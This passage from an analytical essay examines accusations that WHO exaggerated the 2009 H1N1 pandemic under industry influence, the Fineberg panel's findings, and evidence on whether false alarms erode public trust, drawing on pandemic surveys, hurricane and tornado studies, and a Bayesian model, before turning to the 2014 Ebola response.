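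Fred Hayden wrote the annex on antivirals, which told countries that wanted to use these drugs in a pandemic to stockpile them. Hayden confirmed that Roche, the maker of the antiviral oseltamivir, had been paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. Arnold Monto, who wrote about vaccines, had declared fees and research support from Roche and GSK. Karl Nicholson had declared fees and travel money from the same two companies. The scientists said they had reported their interests to WHO, and some had also declared them in medical journals. But WHO published none of these interests with the guidelines, and Chan's office refused to release the declaration forms when the journalists asked.

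Cohen and Carter wrote that a "key question" about 2009 was whether vaccine makers had supporters on the Emergency Committee who had pressed WHO to declare a pandemic, since the declaration triggered the contracts. They found that Monto sat on the committee and had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from GSK in 2009.

Chan replied four days later. "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making," she wrote. She added that WHO had based the alert on criteria that were hard to bend, whatever the motive. But she conceded that WHO needed stricter rules for dealing with industry.

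Other scientists were angrier. David Ozonoff, an epidemiologist at Boston University, told Butler that the reports smeared researchers by insinuating that they would have given different advice without industry money. The *BMJ* writers replied that this was the researcher's interpretation and "not necessarily ours". Their reply is hard to accept, given the question they had asked about the committee. Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota noted that 22 scientists and officials had contributed to the 2004 guidelines, and called it naive to think that three of them had controlled the result.

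Butler also disputed the argument about contracts. According to Butler, several countries, including the United Kingdom, France and Canada, had placed large orders weeks before the declaration. The United States had ordered vaccine ingredients worth more than $900 million on 22 May. When Butler put this timeline to the *BMJ*'s authors, they replied, "You are absolutely right." Butler concluded that the Emergency Committee could not have influenced the orders "in any way".

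The timeline shows that the pandemic declaration didn't set off all the orders, but it doesn't show that WHO's alerts had no effect on them. The committee had been advising Chan since April, so its advice could have affected orders that governments placed in May. British ministers had decided to buy by May, but they signed the order only after the declaration.

WHO had little discretion over the declaration, which is a better reason to doubt that money drove it. By 11 June the virus had clearly spread far enough for phase 6, and if anything WHO was late. Flynn's own report records that China, Japan, the United Kingdom and about a dozen other countries had urged WHO to be careful about declaring a pandemic. The review panel found that WHO had waited until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. If WHO had wanted to activate vaccine contracts, it could have acted sooner.

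The 2004 advice on antivirals left much more room for judgement, so the *BMJ*'s findings matter more here. Hayden had also been a main author of a Roche-sponsored study which reported that oseltamivir reduced hospital admissions by 60%, a figure Cochrane reviewers later could not verify. He might well have given the same advice without Roche's money, since a new vaccine takes months to make and governments wanted something to use in the meantime. But health ministries spent large sums on these drugs, and they should have known that Roche was paying the person who recommended stockpiling them.

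### The secret committee

During the pandemic, WHO named only the chair of its Emergency Committee, John Mackenzie. It said secrecy protected the experts from commercial and other pressure. Yet WHO published the names and interests of its standing advisers on vaccines, who might have faced the same pressure. David Salisbury, who chaired that group, told the *BMJ* that secrecy made sense when experts discussed bioterrorism but did not seem necessary for influenza.

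WHO released the names of its Emergency Committee in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. The committee had 15 members and one adviser, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, according to WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*. Six of the 16 had declared interests, as Knowledge Ecology International reported in *WHO releases names of experts and advisor to the Emergency Committee*. WHO had judged that none of these interests justified excluding anyone, even from part of the discussion. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *WHO swine flu advisors declare links to drug companies* (2010), journalists counted four advisers with industry support beyond the three they had already identified. Flynn welcomed the publication but said of the experts that "regrettably, they got it wrong", according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *As WHO Swine Flu advisors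 are revealed, PACE rapporteur renews call* (2010).

The critics were right to object to the secrecy around WHO's advisers, and the review panel agreed. WHO normally withholds the names of expert advisers until they have finished their work. That is reasonable when they meet for a day, but the Emergency Committee met nine times in more than fifteen months. The panel accepted that WHO had meant to protect the committee's members, but found that the secrecy had made people think WHO had something to hide. The panel also found that WHO had consulted only some of the committee's members when it moved from phase 4 to phase 5, which outsiders could not have known.

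WHO concluded that none of the interests was disqualifying, which makes it harder to understand why it didn't publish them in the spring of 2009. Doing so would have let journalists argue about whether Monto's fees mattered, instead of leaving people to imagine something worse.

### Why WHO would not say "mild"

In Resolution 1749, the Assembly complained that WHO had not revised its position quickly despite "overwhelming evidence" that it had greatly overestimated the danger at first. WHO answered that it had called the pandemic moderate from the beginning and had always reminded people that most patients recovered without treatment.

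Sandman and Lanard agree that WHO often made this point, but don't think it answers the complaint. Most patients recover in any influenza pandemic. Even in 1918, more than 95% of cases in most places in industrialised countries were mild. A pandemic is mild if it causes few deaths and little disruption compared with other pandemics.

The 2009 pandemic looks very mild compared with WHO's own earlier estimates. Before 2009, WHO had estimated that a pandemic would kill 2 to 7.4 million people worldwide in a best-case scenario. The highest of the later estimates for 2009, 575,400 deaths, is less than a third of the low end of that range. On 11 May 2009 WHO described the disease as "overwhelmingly mild outside Mexico". By early June Keiji Fukuda, its senior influenza official, was hesitating to call it mild, and from then on WHO called it "moderate".

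WHO had one good argument for this choice, since so many of the dead were young. Sandman and Lanard cite an American study by Cécile Viboud and colleagues that compared the years of life lost in different outbreaks, adjusted for population size. It estimated a loss of about 1.97 million years in 2009, compared with 1.69 million in the 1968 pandemic and 2.70 million in the 1957 pandemic. These figures show that 2009 was a serious event, but WHO had for years described the 1957 and 1968 pandemics as mild, or relatively mild. Sandman and Lanard also observe that no official plan they knew of had measured a pandemic's severity by years of life lost. Experts began to recommend the measure after the death count turned out low.

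WHO was also slow to lower its alert. The 2009 guidance included a "post-peak" period for when infections had fallen in most countries but another wave was still possible. On 3 June 2010 Chan said that the most intense activity had probably passed in many parts of the world, but WHO stayed at phase 6 until August. Sandman and Lanard guess that its officials felt under attack and did not want to appear to give in. WHO's reaction to dissent among its own officials fits that guess. In April 2010 a reporter asked the director of its South-East Asia office whether the scare had been exaggerated by WHO. He replied, "Yes, it was." WHO issued a retraction in his name within hours.

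The complaint is much less fair for the spring of 2009. The review panel judged WHO by what it knew at the time, and the early clinical reports were frightening. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Many of the patients were young. As late as August, scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. WHO's alarm in June was reasonable, but by the end of the year it had good grounds for telling the public that the outcome was better than it had feared.

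Officials probably worried that the word "mild" would make people complacent. Sandman and Lanard think that avoiding it had the same effect. They think WHO should have said that the pandemic was mild so far, and then warned that it could worsen, that little was known about the pandemic in poor countries, and that some groups faced much greater danger. WHO gave all these warnings but sounded out of touch because it didn't say that the pandemic was mild so far, which most listeners already knew.

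### What the Fineberg panel found

Chan proposed an outside review in January 2010, and the panel published its report the following year. At meetings in Geneva open to governments and the press, the panel heard from witnesses including Flynn, Jefferson, the editor of the *BMJ*, vaccine manufacturers and WHO's own staff. WHO gave the panel full access to internal documents, although members had to sign non-disclosure agreements before seeing confidential legal ones. The panel released its draft conclusions for comment before its final meeting. It did not assess individual countries or ask whether the response was worth its cost, so the report does not show whether governments wasted money.

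On the central accusation, the panel found "no evidence of malfeasance", and no sign that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. It added that no critic had produced direct evidence of such influence. The panel thought the critics had overlooked a simpler explanation, which was that public health officials see it as their job to prevent deaths and would rather do too much than too little.

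This finding is strong evidence against a corrupt bargain, which would probably have left some trace in the documents or interviews. It is weaker evidence against subtler bias, because a scientist who has worked with a company for years may sincerely overrate its product, and no internal memo would record that. The panel did criticise WHO for lacking a sufficiently robust, open system for handling conflicts of interest. Fineberg took a stricter view than WHO, telling the *BMJ* that "revealing is not enough" for experts whose judgement shapes policy.

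Besides the lack of a clear measure of severity, the panel named other failings that had little to do with drug companies:

- The system of phases had more stages than there were different responses to them.
- Weekly requests for data overwhelmed some countries, whose officials doubted that anyone was using the results.
- WHO's technical units separately produced more guidance documents than anyone could manage.
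- Disputes over liability and regulation delayed donated vaccine, although 78 million doses eventually reached 77 countries.

WHO's communications had also faltered at a critical time. When interest peaked in May 2009, more than 45 press officers were answering questions at its headquarters. In mid-June, just after declaring phase 6, WHO cut this team to three people and stopped its routine press conferences on the pandemic. Media criticism began in July, but WHO did not respond to the charge about industry until 3 December, nearly five months later. WHO's *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 briefing note 19* (2009) described the criticisms as "understandable but unfounded". The panel thought that some were well founded, and that WHO should have admitted its mistakes and rebutted the other criticisms far more vigorously.

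The panel's most worrying conclusion was that the world was "ill-prepared" for a severe pandemic, in which tens of millions of people would be at risk of dying. The International Health Regulations required every country to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks by 2012. Only 128 of 194 countries answered WHO's progress questionnaire, and as few as 10% of those said they had fully established these capacities. The panel thought most governments had prepared too little, whereas someone who had read only Flynn's report might have concluded that they had prepared too much.

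The panel may not have been independent enough to clear WHO. Flynn objected that some of its members had also sat on the Emergency Committee, whose work they were supposed to judge, and singled out the committee's chair, Mackenzie. Cohen and Carter found that 13 of the panel's 29 members were on the roster from which WHO chooses its emergency advisers. Mackenzie later resigned from the panel and appeared before it as a witness, which removed the most obvious conflict, but WHO staff still wrote many of the panel's background papers.

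The objection is fair, but the report does not read like a whitewash. The committee upheld the charge of secrecy, much of the complaint about the definition and part of the complaint about conflicts of interest. In a 1978 study of an earlier American swine flu campaign, Fineberg and Richard Neustadt had also warned that expert panels tend towards "group think" and overselling, a passage that Flynn quoted with approval. The finding of no malfeasance would still carry more weight if it came from a body with no ties to WHO. Flynn's inquiry was not such a body either, and it produced no evidence of malfeasance.

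### The other parliamentary inquiries

The European Parliament, which is part of the EU, declined to set up a committee of investigation in May 2010 but passed a resolution on the pandemic on 8 March 2011. Michèle Rivasi, a French Green who had taken part in the Council of Europe's March hearing and had accused WHO of staging events, wrote the resolution. It was milder than her accusation. Members concluded that the highest alert had led "in some cases" to disproportionate decisions, according to the summary on Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work. They called for the publication of all experts' interests and approved of voluntary joint purchases of vaccine. They also encouraged more support for the EU's disease agency, ECDC, according to its *European Parliament resolution on the evaluation of the management of H1N1 influenza*.

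Part of their case rested on the familiar mistake of comparing reported deaths with estimated deaths. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of the management of H1N1 influenza in 2009-2010 in the EU* compared 2,900 reported pandemic deaths in Europe with a statistical estimate of 40,000 deaths in a moderate influenza season.

The Parliament also urged WHO to add severity to its definition of a pandemic. Fineberg's panel wanted WHO to measure severity but to keep it out of the definition. The panel's approach seems better, because severity is hard to estimate early, differs from place to place and can change between waves. If WHO had to establish severity before declaring a pandemic, the declaration might come too late to be useful.

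In France, both houses of parliament opened inquiries in 2010. The National Assembly looked at how the government had planned, explained and run the vaccination campaign. The Senate examined the role of drug companies and objected to much of how they had dealt with the French state, including the vaccine contracts. Those objections were separate from the question of whether the companies had influenced WHO's declaration, although people who were angry about the cost had little reason to distinguish the two.

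### How a fringe charge became respectable

In December 2009, the claim that the pandemic was fake came from Wodarg, a few colleagues and many websites. Six months later, a medical journal and a European assembly supported it, at least in part. The *Daily Mail* ran the headline "Drug firms 'encouraged world health body to exaggerate swine flu threat'" on 4 June 2010.

Sandman and Lanard call the charge absurd but blame WHO for people believing it. They think WHO's worst error was refusing to call the pandemic mild, followed by being evasive about the definition of a pandemic and then by being slow to take concerns about conflicts of interest seriously. People who had just lived through a mild pandemic heard WHO describe something worse and wondered why, and a story about drug companies seemed to explain it. While writing their article, Sandman and Lanard asked acquaintances in WHO's regional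 offices whether they or their colleagues saw the pandemic as anything but mild. All who replied said no. The sample was small and informal, but it suggests that headquarters had trouble convincing even WHO's own staff.

Abeysinghe puts less weight on WHO's choice of words. She argues that WHO had to act before the evidence was available and never settled what kind of event H1N1 was. Nobody could say with authority how severe the virus would be, or how severe an outbreak had to be to count as a pandemic, so outsiders could challenge every part of WHO's account, including whether the illness was influenza at all. Politicians and the public also expect to question scientific institutions much more than they once did. On this view, WHO would have faced some challenge even with an excellent press office.

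The two explanations are compatible, but Sandman and Lanard's better explains why critics accused WHO of fraud in particular. Few people made that accusation in May 2009, when uncertainty was greatest. It spread as uncertainty shrank and the gap grew between how WHO described the pandemic and what most people experienced. Still, better communication might not have protected WHO from the accusation. It had raised its highest alert for a virus that most Europeans barely noticed, and their governments had paid for vaccine that few people wanted. The *BMJ* acknowledged in an editorial that the mild outcome had almost certainly contributed to the scrutiny.

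The critics themselves foresaw that a loss of trust could do harm. In Resolution 1749, members warned that a loss of confidence in health institutions "may prove disastrous" if the next pandemic were much more severe. Flynn feared that officials had "cried 'wolf' so often" that people would ignore the next warning and refuse vaccination. Both thought openness would restore trust. But Flynn also wanted governments to be more critical of future pandemic warnings, which is hard to reconcile with wanting the public to heed them.

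Neither the resolution nor Flynn's report addresses whether the inquiry itself might reduce trust. A reader of the *Daily Mail* could come to doubt WHO because the pandemic had been mild, because WHO had been secretive, or because a parliamentary report had hinted at corruption. Only the first is alarm fatigue in the strict sense. All three occurred within about a year and involved the same organisation, so a later fall in trust would not by itself show which had caused it.

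## Do people ignore a warning after the last one seemed false?

Flynn feared that the public would ignore the next pandemic warning. To check this, researchers need to know what people thought before and after 2009, but few surveys had asked beforehand. One that had was in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, where the health department added questions about pandemic influenza to a regular telephone survey in early 2007, when H5N1 was the main worry. Taylor, Stevens and colleagues asked the same questions again as the H1N1 pandemic was fading (*Crying wolf?*, 2012).

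### Before and after in New South Wales

The survey had six questions that Barr, Raphael and colleagues had tried out on about 400 adults in *Pandemic influenza in Australia* (2008). Three were about how likely a pandemic was, how concerned people would be for themselves or their families, and how much they had changed their lives because of the possibility. The other three were about how willing people would be to get vaccinated, isolate themselves and wear a face mask. Interviewers reached 2,081 people between January and March 2007, and 2,038 between 29 October 2009 and 20 February 2010.

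| Share answering "very" or "extremely" | 2007 | 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely that a pandemic will occur | 14.9% | 42.8% |
| Concerned for self or family | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Willing to be vaccinated | 75.4% | 64.6% |

Willingness to wear a mask fell by 2.5 percentage points and willingness to isolate by 1.6. After adjusting for other differences between respondents, Taylor and colleagues found a significant change for vaccination and masks but not for isolation.

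Unlike the villagers in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, who stop believing that a wolf is coming, people in New South Wales became almost three times as likely to expect a pandemic. Their idea of a pandemic seems to have changed. Before 2009, many people thought a pandemic was both widespread and terrible, and then they lived through one that most of them barely noticed. Concern was the only attitude associated with greater willingness to take all three precautions in both surveys, so a fall in concern could well have made people less willing to act.

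People can become less concerned without losing trust. Taylor and colleagues suggest that some people may have worried less because the authorities had handled H1N1 well. Someone who believed that could have given the same answers as someone who thought the threat had been hyped, and none of the six questions asked about trust in health officials.

People also did not assume that the next pandemic would be like the last. *Factors Associated with Increased Risk Perception of Pandemic Influenza in Australia* (Jacobs, Taylor and colleagues, 2010) cites a national sample from August and September 2009 in which 22% were quite or extremely concerned that they or a relative would catch swine flu. A few months later, 32.5% of people in New South Wales were highly concerned about a future pandemic. The questions and samples differed, so the gap is only suggestive.

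The 11-point fall in willingness to be vaccinated is the most worrying result, but the two surveys reached different people nearly three years apart, so they can't show that the pandemic caused it. The second survey also began shortly after the H1N1 vaccine became available, amid heavy media coverage of doubts about its safety. If people had stopped believing health warnings in general, their willingness to isolate themselves should also have fallen, but it hardly changed. Doubts about the vaccine itself probably explain part of the fall.

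Intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour. In Australian surveys before the H1N1 vaccine arrived, 55% to 67% of people expected to have it, but only 18.1% did. The main reasons people gave for not having it were that they thought the pandemic posed little risk to them and worried about side effects.

The second survey can't show how much further harm the inquiries did, because interviews ended four months before Flynn's committee and the *BMJ* published their findings. Wodarg's accusations were already in the newspapers, and in February 2010 the Australian magazine Inside Story discussed whether recent events had undermined trust in the official response. But most respondents were probably reacting to the mildness of the pandemic and the arguments about the vaccine.

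### Vaccination after 2009

*Population Responses during the Pandemic Phase of the Influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 Epidemic* (Yeung, Lau and colleagues, 2017) reports seven surveys of the same 503 adults in Hong Kong, whose responses varied with the course of the pandemic. But the surveys stopped in July 2010, long before another warning could show whether those people would ignore it. The best evidence for later years comes from national vaccination figures.

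The most worrying figures come from France, where the national health survey found that about 10% of adults opposed vaccination in general in 2005 and about 38% did in 2010. Seasonal influenza vaccination among people at high risk, mostly older or chronically ill people, fell from about 60% in the winter of 2009–10 to about 52% a year later, and it stayed at or below that level for the rest of the decade.

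WHO issued the same warning to other countries, where vaccination did not fall similarly. In England, about 72% of people over 65 had a seasonal influenza vaccine in 2009–10, and about 73% did the following winter. In the United States, the adult rate stayed near 40% while the rate among children rose from about 44% to 51%. If a false alarm from WHO were enough to put people off vaccination, rates should have fallen in these countries too.

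Several parts of the French experience could explain the backlash there. The government had bought far more vaccine than it used and had bypassed family doctors, whom many patients trusted. In late 2010 France also had a major scandal over Mediator, a diabetes drug that had damaged patients' hearts, and news of narcolepsy after Pandemrix was spreading. About half of those who opposed vaccination in 2010 named the pandemic vaccine specifically, and opposition had fallen to about 25% by 2016. The backlash probably did real harm, but much of it seems to have been distrust of vaccines and of the people who sold and regulated them, which is different from disbelieving a warning about a disease.

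COVID-19 then tested these attitudes against a much deadlier virus. In March 2020, about a quarter of French adults said they would refuse a vaccine if one became available. By early 2022, about nine in ten people in France aged 12 or over had completed a first course. In Australia, more than nine in ten people aged 16 or over had received two doses by the end of 2021, although only 64.6% of people in New South Wales had been highly willing to be vaccinated in 2009–10. Both countries kept unvaccinated people out of many public places, so these figures partly reflect pressure. Still, attitudes after a mild pandemic poorly predicted what most people did in a severe one. National totals can't show whether people who had felt misled in 2009 held out longer than others, because that would require a panel like Hong Kong's that followed the same people for another decade.

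### Cancelled shocks and a faulty siren

Researchers have studied false alarms for much longer in other fields, where warnings are more frequent. Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, ran the founding experiments and described them in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they were about to receive a painful electric shock, then cancelled it. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the volunteers found the warnings less credible after each false alarm.

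In some of the experiments, people could also protect themselves. Three successive warnings gave them three minutes to act before the shock, and Breznitz found that most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. The experiments show that false alarms can reduce fear and trust under controlled conditions. But the volunteers heard the same warning from the same source several times in a short period and had little else to judge it by. Someone deciding about a pandemic can ask a doctor, read the news and see whether the neighbours are ill.

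Carnation, Washington, came closer to the laboratory conditions. The town lies downstream of a 200-foot dam, and in July 2020 a crew working on its warning system accidentally set off sirens and loudspeakers announcing that the dam had failed. Many residents fled, and some thought they were about to die. Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and saw that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew that waiting was probably a mistake.

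Carnation is a convincing case of alarm fatigue, but its alarms went off because of malfunctions, when nothing was wrong at the dam. The 2009 warnings were about a real virus, and officials misjudged how dangerous it would be, so a hurricane that changes course is a better comparison.

### Two hurricanes in South Carolina

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed people outside large shops on the South Carolina coast. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) presents the results for 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach.

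Evacuation rose after the first false alarm, from about 42% for Bertha to 60% for Fran. But Fran was the stronger storm, and even more people might have left without the false alarm. Individual decisions are more informative than these totals. About three-quarters of people either left both times or stayed both times.

When asked about a future hurricane, 48% said their decision would depend on factors such as the storm's strength and path, and 21% said they would not leave. Only a few of those who would not leave blamed earlier false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe, or at least safer than anywhere else, and 81% of them had stayed for both Bertha and Fran. Dow concluded that earlier false alarms had played only a minor part.

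Between 15% and 18% of people named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, compared with 6% to 8% for the governor's office. Among those who said that it depended, fewer than 2% mentioned orders from the governor or local officials. Dow and Cutter thought that officials had lost credibility, but that is hard to establish without interviews from before Bertha. People may instead have preferred to look at the storm track themselves. Either way, they could pay little attention to officials and still leave when the danger looked serious.

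Other evidence suggests that false alarms do make people less likely to act on later warnings. *Behavioral Fatigue* (2020), a review, describes many reports of people who stopped evacuating after several false alarms, some of whom died when a wildfire, hurricane or mudslide arrived. It adds that these people may have been tired in the ordinary sense. Evacuating a family is exhausting, and someone who has done it twice for nothing may believe the third warning but be unable to face evacuating again.

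### The dispute over tornado warnings

Tornado warnings provide more data than hurricane warnings because the US National Weather Service issues so many, and about three-quarters are false alarms. The share of false alarms varies from place to place, so researchers can test whether people who live with more of them take warnings less seriously.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common, even after accounting for factors such as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. A one-standard-deviation rise in the share of false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This result is especially worrying because it concerns deaths rather than opinions. But Simmons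 and Sutter did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning, and places with more false alarms may have differed in other ways that made tornadoes deadlier.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people in 17 counties, usually within a month of a tornado or tornado warning, and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. The team estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in the share of false alarms went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of taking shelter.

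The same people didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. Most of the counties had false alarm rates above 50%, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10. The true rate predicted whether they had taken action, but their ratings did not. People may learn from uneventful warnings without keeping count. But there were only 17 counties, each with a single true rate, so a few unusual counties could have produced the pattern. Also, only 11% of the people the team tried to reach took part.

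*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a later and larger study, surveyed 4,162 people online in the south-eastern United States and found that the local false alarm rate did not predict whether they had taken protective action. About 30% of them lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to have acted, and so were people who thought the alerts were accurate. It's hard to see how both beliefs could encourage people to take shelter. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely score high on both questions and are also quicker to act.

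Differences between the three studies could explain why their findings disagree. Lim and colleagues studied counties where the false alarm rate averaged about 88%, so they had few counties with reliable warnings for comparison. Simmons and Sutter covered much more varied places, but had to infer behaviour from casualties. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017), James Spann, a forecaster in Alabama, said that a high false alarm rate had "killed people" in the tornadoes of 2011. Spann may be right, but people often blame false alarms after a disaster, and nobody knows how many of the dead would have taken shelter if earlier warnings had been more accurate.

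People also mean different things by a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that was never justified, and a few of them mentioned lies. After 2009, someone in the first group could have thought WHO was unlucky, while someone in the second could have agreed with Wodarg.

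### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used a computer game about icy roads to vary the false alarm rate while keeping everything else the same. The details are in LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014).

Students played the manager of a road company for 60 winter nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to salt the roads, which cost $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. By the same rule as for buying vaccine, salting was worth the cost whenever the chance of frost was above 20%.

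A computer program also advised most of the players. It recommended salt when the chance of frost reached 10% for some players, and 20%, 30% or 40% for others. Half of the advised groups saw the chance of frost alongside the recommendation. LeClerc excluded people who had not taken the game seriously, which left 354 players. The average cost per night in the table is based on the chance of frost, so luck doesn't affect it.

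| Chance of frost that triggered advice to salt | Advice that proved false | Trust (1–6), advice only | Trust (1–6), advice and probability | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.29 | 2.38 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.42 | 2.83 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.69 | 2.77 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.57 | 2.94 | $1,042 | $997 |

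Even the best possible advice, given at 20%, was wrong 64% of the time. Following it every night would have cost players $920 on average, but they did not trust it enough to do so. In an earlier version of the game, with a slightly higher penalty, players followed similar advice for an average of only three nights before abandoning it.

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but this cry-wolf effect was small. Raising the trigger from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, the quality of players' decisions or how closely they followed the advice. At 40%, the program failed to warn of 11 of the 18 freezing nights, compared with two at 20%.

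Telling people the probability helped more. With the trigger at 20%, players who saw the probability of frost made better decisions and followed the advice more closely. They also seemed to trust it more, although this could have been due to chance. A manager who reads "25% chance of frost, salt the roads" knows that the night will probably stay above freezing, and has less reason to feel misled when it does.

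LeClerc varied the false alarm rate in the experiment only between 53% and 68%, so even the most reliable advice was wrong more often than right. The results therefore can't show how people would treat a source that is usually correct. The players were also students who stood to win only a few dollars. Unlike people facing pandemics, they learned each night whether the advice had been right.

Warning less often can damage trust too. In an online experiment described by Nautilus, Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues gave people forecasts of extreme seasons and points to spend on protection. People spent less when the forecasts often gave false alarms. When the forecasts often missed real extremes, people spent more even after a forecast of safety, because they had stopped believing it. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) describes lasting criticism of officials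 who failed to warn of volcanic eruptions, such as Ontake's in Japan in 2014. Sandman (2014) observes in *Pandemic Flu and Other Infectious Diseases Index* that after a mild epidemic people are angry that officials exaggerated and wasted money, and after a severe one they are angry that officials did not prepare and warn them more.

### How much trust should a false alarm cost?

Some loss of trust after a false alarm is reasonable, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much. Imagine a listener who thinks that a source of warnings is either careful or alarmist. Half of a careful source's alarms prove false, compared with 90% of an alarmist's. The listener starts out 80% sure that the source is careful, and then an alarm proves false. The new probability that the source is careful is

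(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.40 / 0.58 ≈ 69%.

A second false alarm lowers it to 55% and a third to 41%. The listener is reasoning correctly. Alarmists raise false alarms more often than other sources do, so each false alarm is some evidence that the source is an alarmist.

However, a listener deciding what to do needs to know how likely the next alarm is to be real. That probability falls more slowly, because even an alarmist is right 10% of the time.

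| False alarms so far | Chance that the source is careful | Chance that the next alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 42% |
| 1 | 69% | 38% |
| 2 | 55% | 32% |
| 3 | 41% | 26% |

If a precaution costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent, as salting did, the listener should keep acting until the fifth false alarm. If it costs a hundredth, the listener should never stop, since even someone known to be an alarmist is right often enough to be worth heeding. But if it costs 40% of the loss, a single false alarm justifies ignoring the next warning. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* similarly argues that anyone who can use earthquake alerts at all must tolerate some false ones.

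A real alarm restores more trust than a false one removes. In this example, a real alarm multiplies the odds that the source is careful by five, while a false alarm cuts them to five-ninths of what they were. After three false alarms and one real one, the listener would be about 77% sure that the source was careful, nearly as sure as at the start.

People lose too much trust when they treat a false alarm as stronger evidence than it is, such as by counting it more than once. WHO raised its alert several times in 2009, and newspapers wrote about the unused vaccine for years, but there was only one pandemic. Someone who lost a little more trust with every article would end up far too sceptical. Another mistake is to blame people who had nothing to do with the warning, for example by distrusting a family doctor because WHO kept its advisers' names secret.

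People can also forget what the warning said. Suppose a source gives a danger a 10% chance and the danger does not occur. That would happen 90% of the time if the estimate were right, and 99% of the time if the source were alarmist and the true chance were only 1%. These rates are so close that a listener who was 80% confident in the estimate should still be about 78% confident. WHO had said in June 2009 that it expected a moderate pandemic, so the low death toll was only weak evidence against it.

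By the same reasoning, alarm fatigue should lead people to give up precautions with large drawbacks before those with small ones. In New South Wales nearly the opposite happened. Willingness to isolate barely changed while willingness to be vaccinated fell by 11 points, even though staying at home for a week is a far greater burden for most people than an injection. That would make sense if people had come to see the vaccine as riskier than before, so that its drawbacks no longer seemed small.

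## Did the backlash make health officials slower to raise the alarm?

Margaret Chan and her senior staff at WHO spent much of 2010 answering accusations of fraud. Chan was still Director-General in 2014, when WHO faced an outbreak of Ebola, a far deadlier disease. Several critics of WHO's response to Ebola think the experience of 2010 made the organization slow to raise the alarm. Others have suggested that memories of 2009 also slowed the response to COVID-19.

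### How blame could delay an alarm

When an official declares an emergency over an outbreak that then fades, the harm is easy to see in unused vaccine and lost trade. The harm from waiting another two weeks is much harder to see, because nobody can tell which deaths an earlier declaration would have prevented. An official who expects blame for a false alarm but not for a short delay therefore has a reason to wait for more proof. This differs from alarm fatigue among the public, because the official may still take the danger very seriously.

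Let *p* be the probability that an outbreak is serious, *F* the blame for a false alarm, and *D* the blame for waiting if the outbreak does prove serious. Declaring at once brings less expected blame if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*).

If a false alarm and a delay bring equal blame, the official should declare once a serious outbreak is more likely than not. If a false alarm brings four times as much blame as a delay, the threshold rises to 80%. Suppose the probability is now 50%, and each week's reports are twice as likely in a serious outbreak as in one that will fade. The odds of a serious outbreak then double every week, so the probability reaches 80% after two weeks. If cases double every two weeks, there will be twice as many by the time the official declares.

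The best evidence that the backlash slowed health officials after 2009 would be a memo or minutes in which somebody argued for waiting because of the earlier criticism. But few people write down that they fear for their reputation, so a lack of such documents is only weak evidence against the idea. Testimony from participants would also help, although past criticism is a more comfortable explanation for a late alarm than incompetence. Another sign would be if WHO had begun to demand more proof than it had in 2009 for a comparable threat.

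### Nine weeks in 2014

Ebola spreads through contact with body fluids and had killed up to 90% of patients in earlier outbreaks. On 22 March 2014 a laboratory in Lyon confirmed it in blood samples from Guinea, in West Africa. Within weeks, WHO staff were sending urgent messages to headquarters in Geneva. In mid-April Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, wrote an email with the subject line "WE NEED SUPPORT", in which he described the known cases as "the tip of an iceberg".

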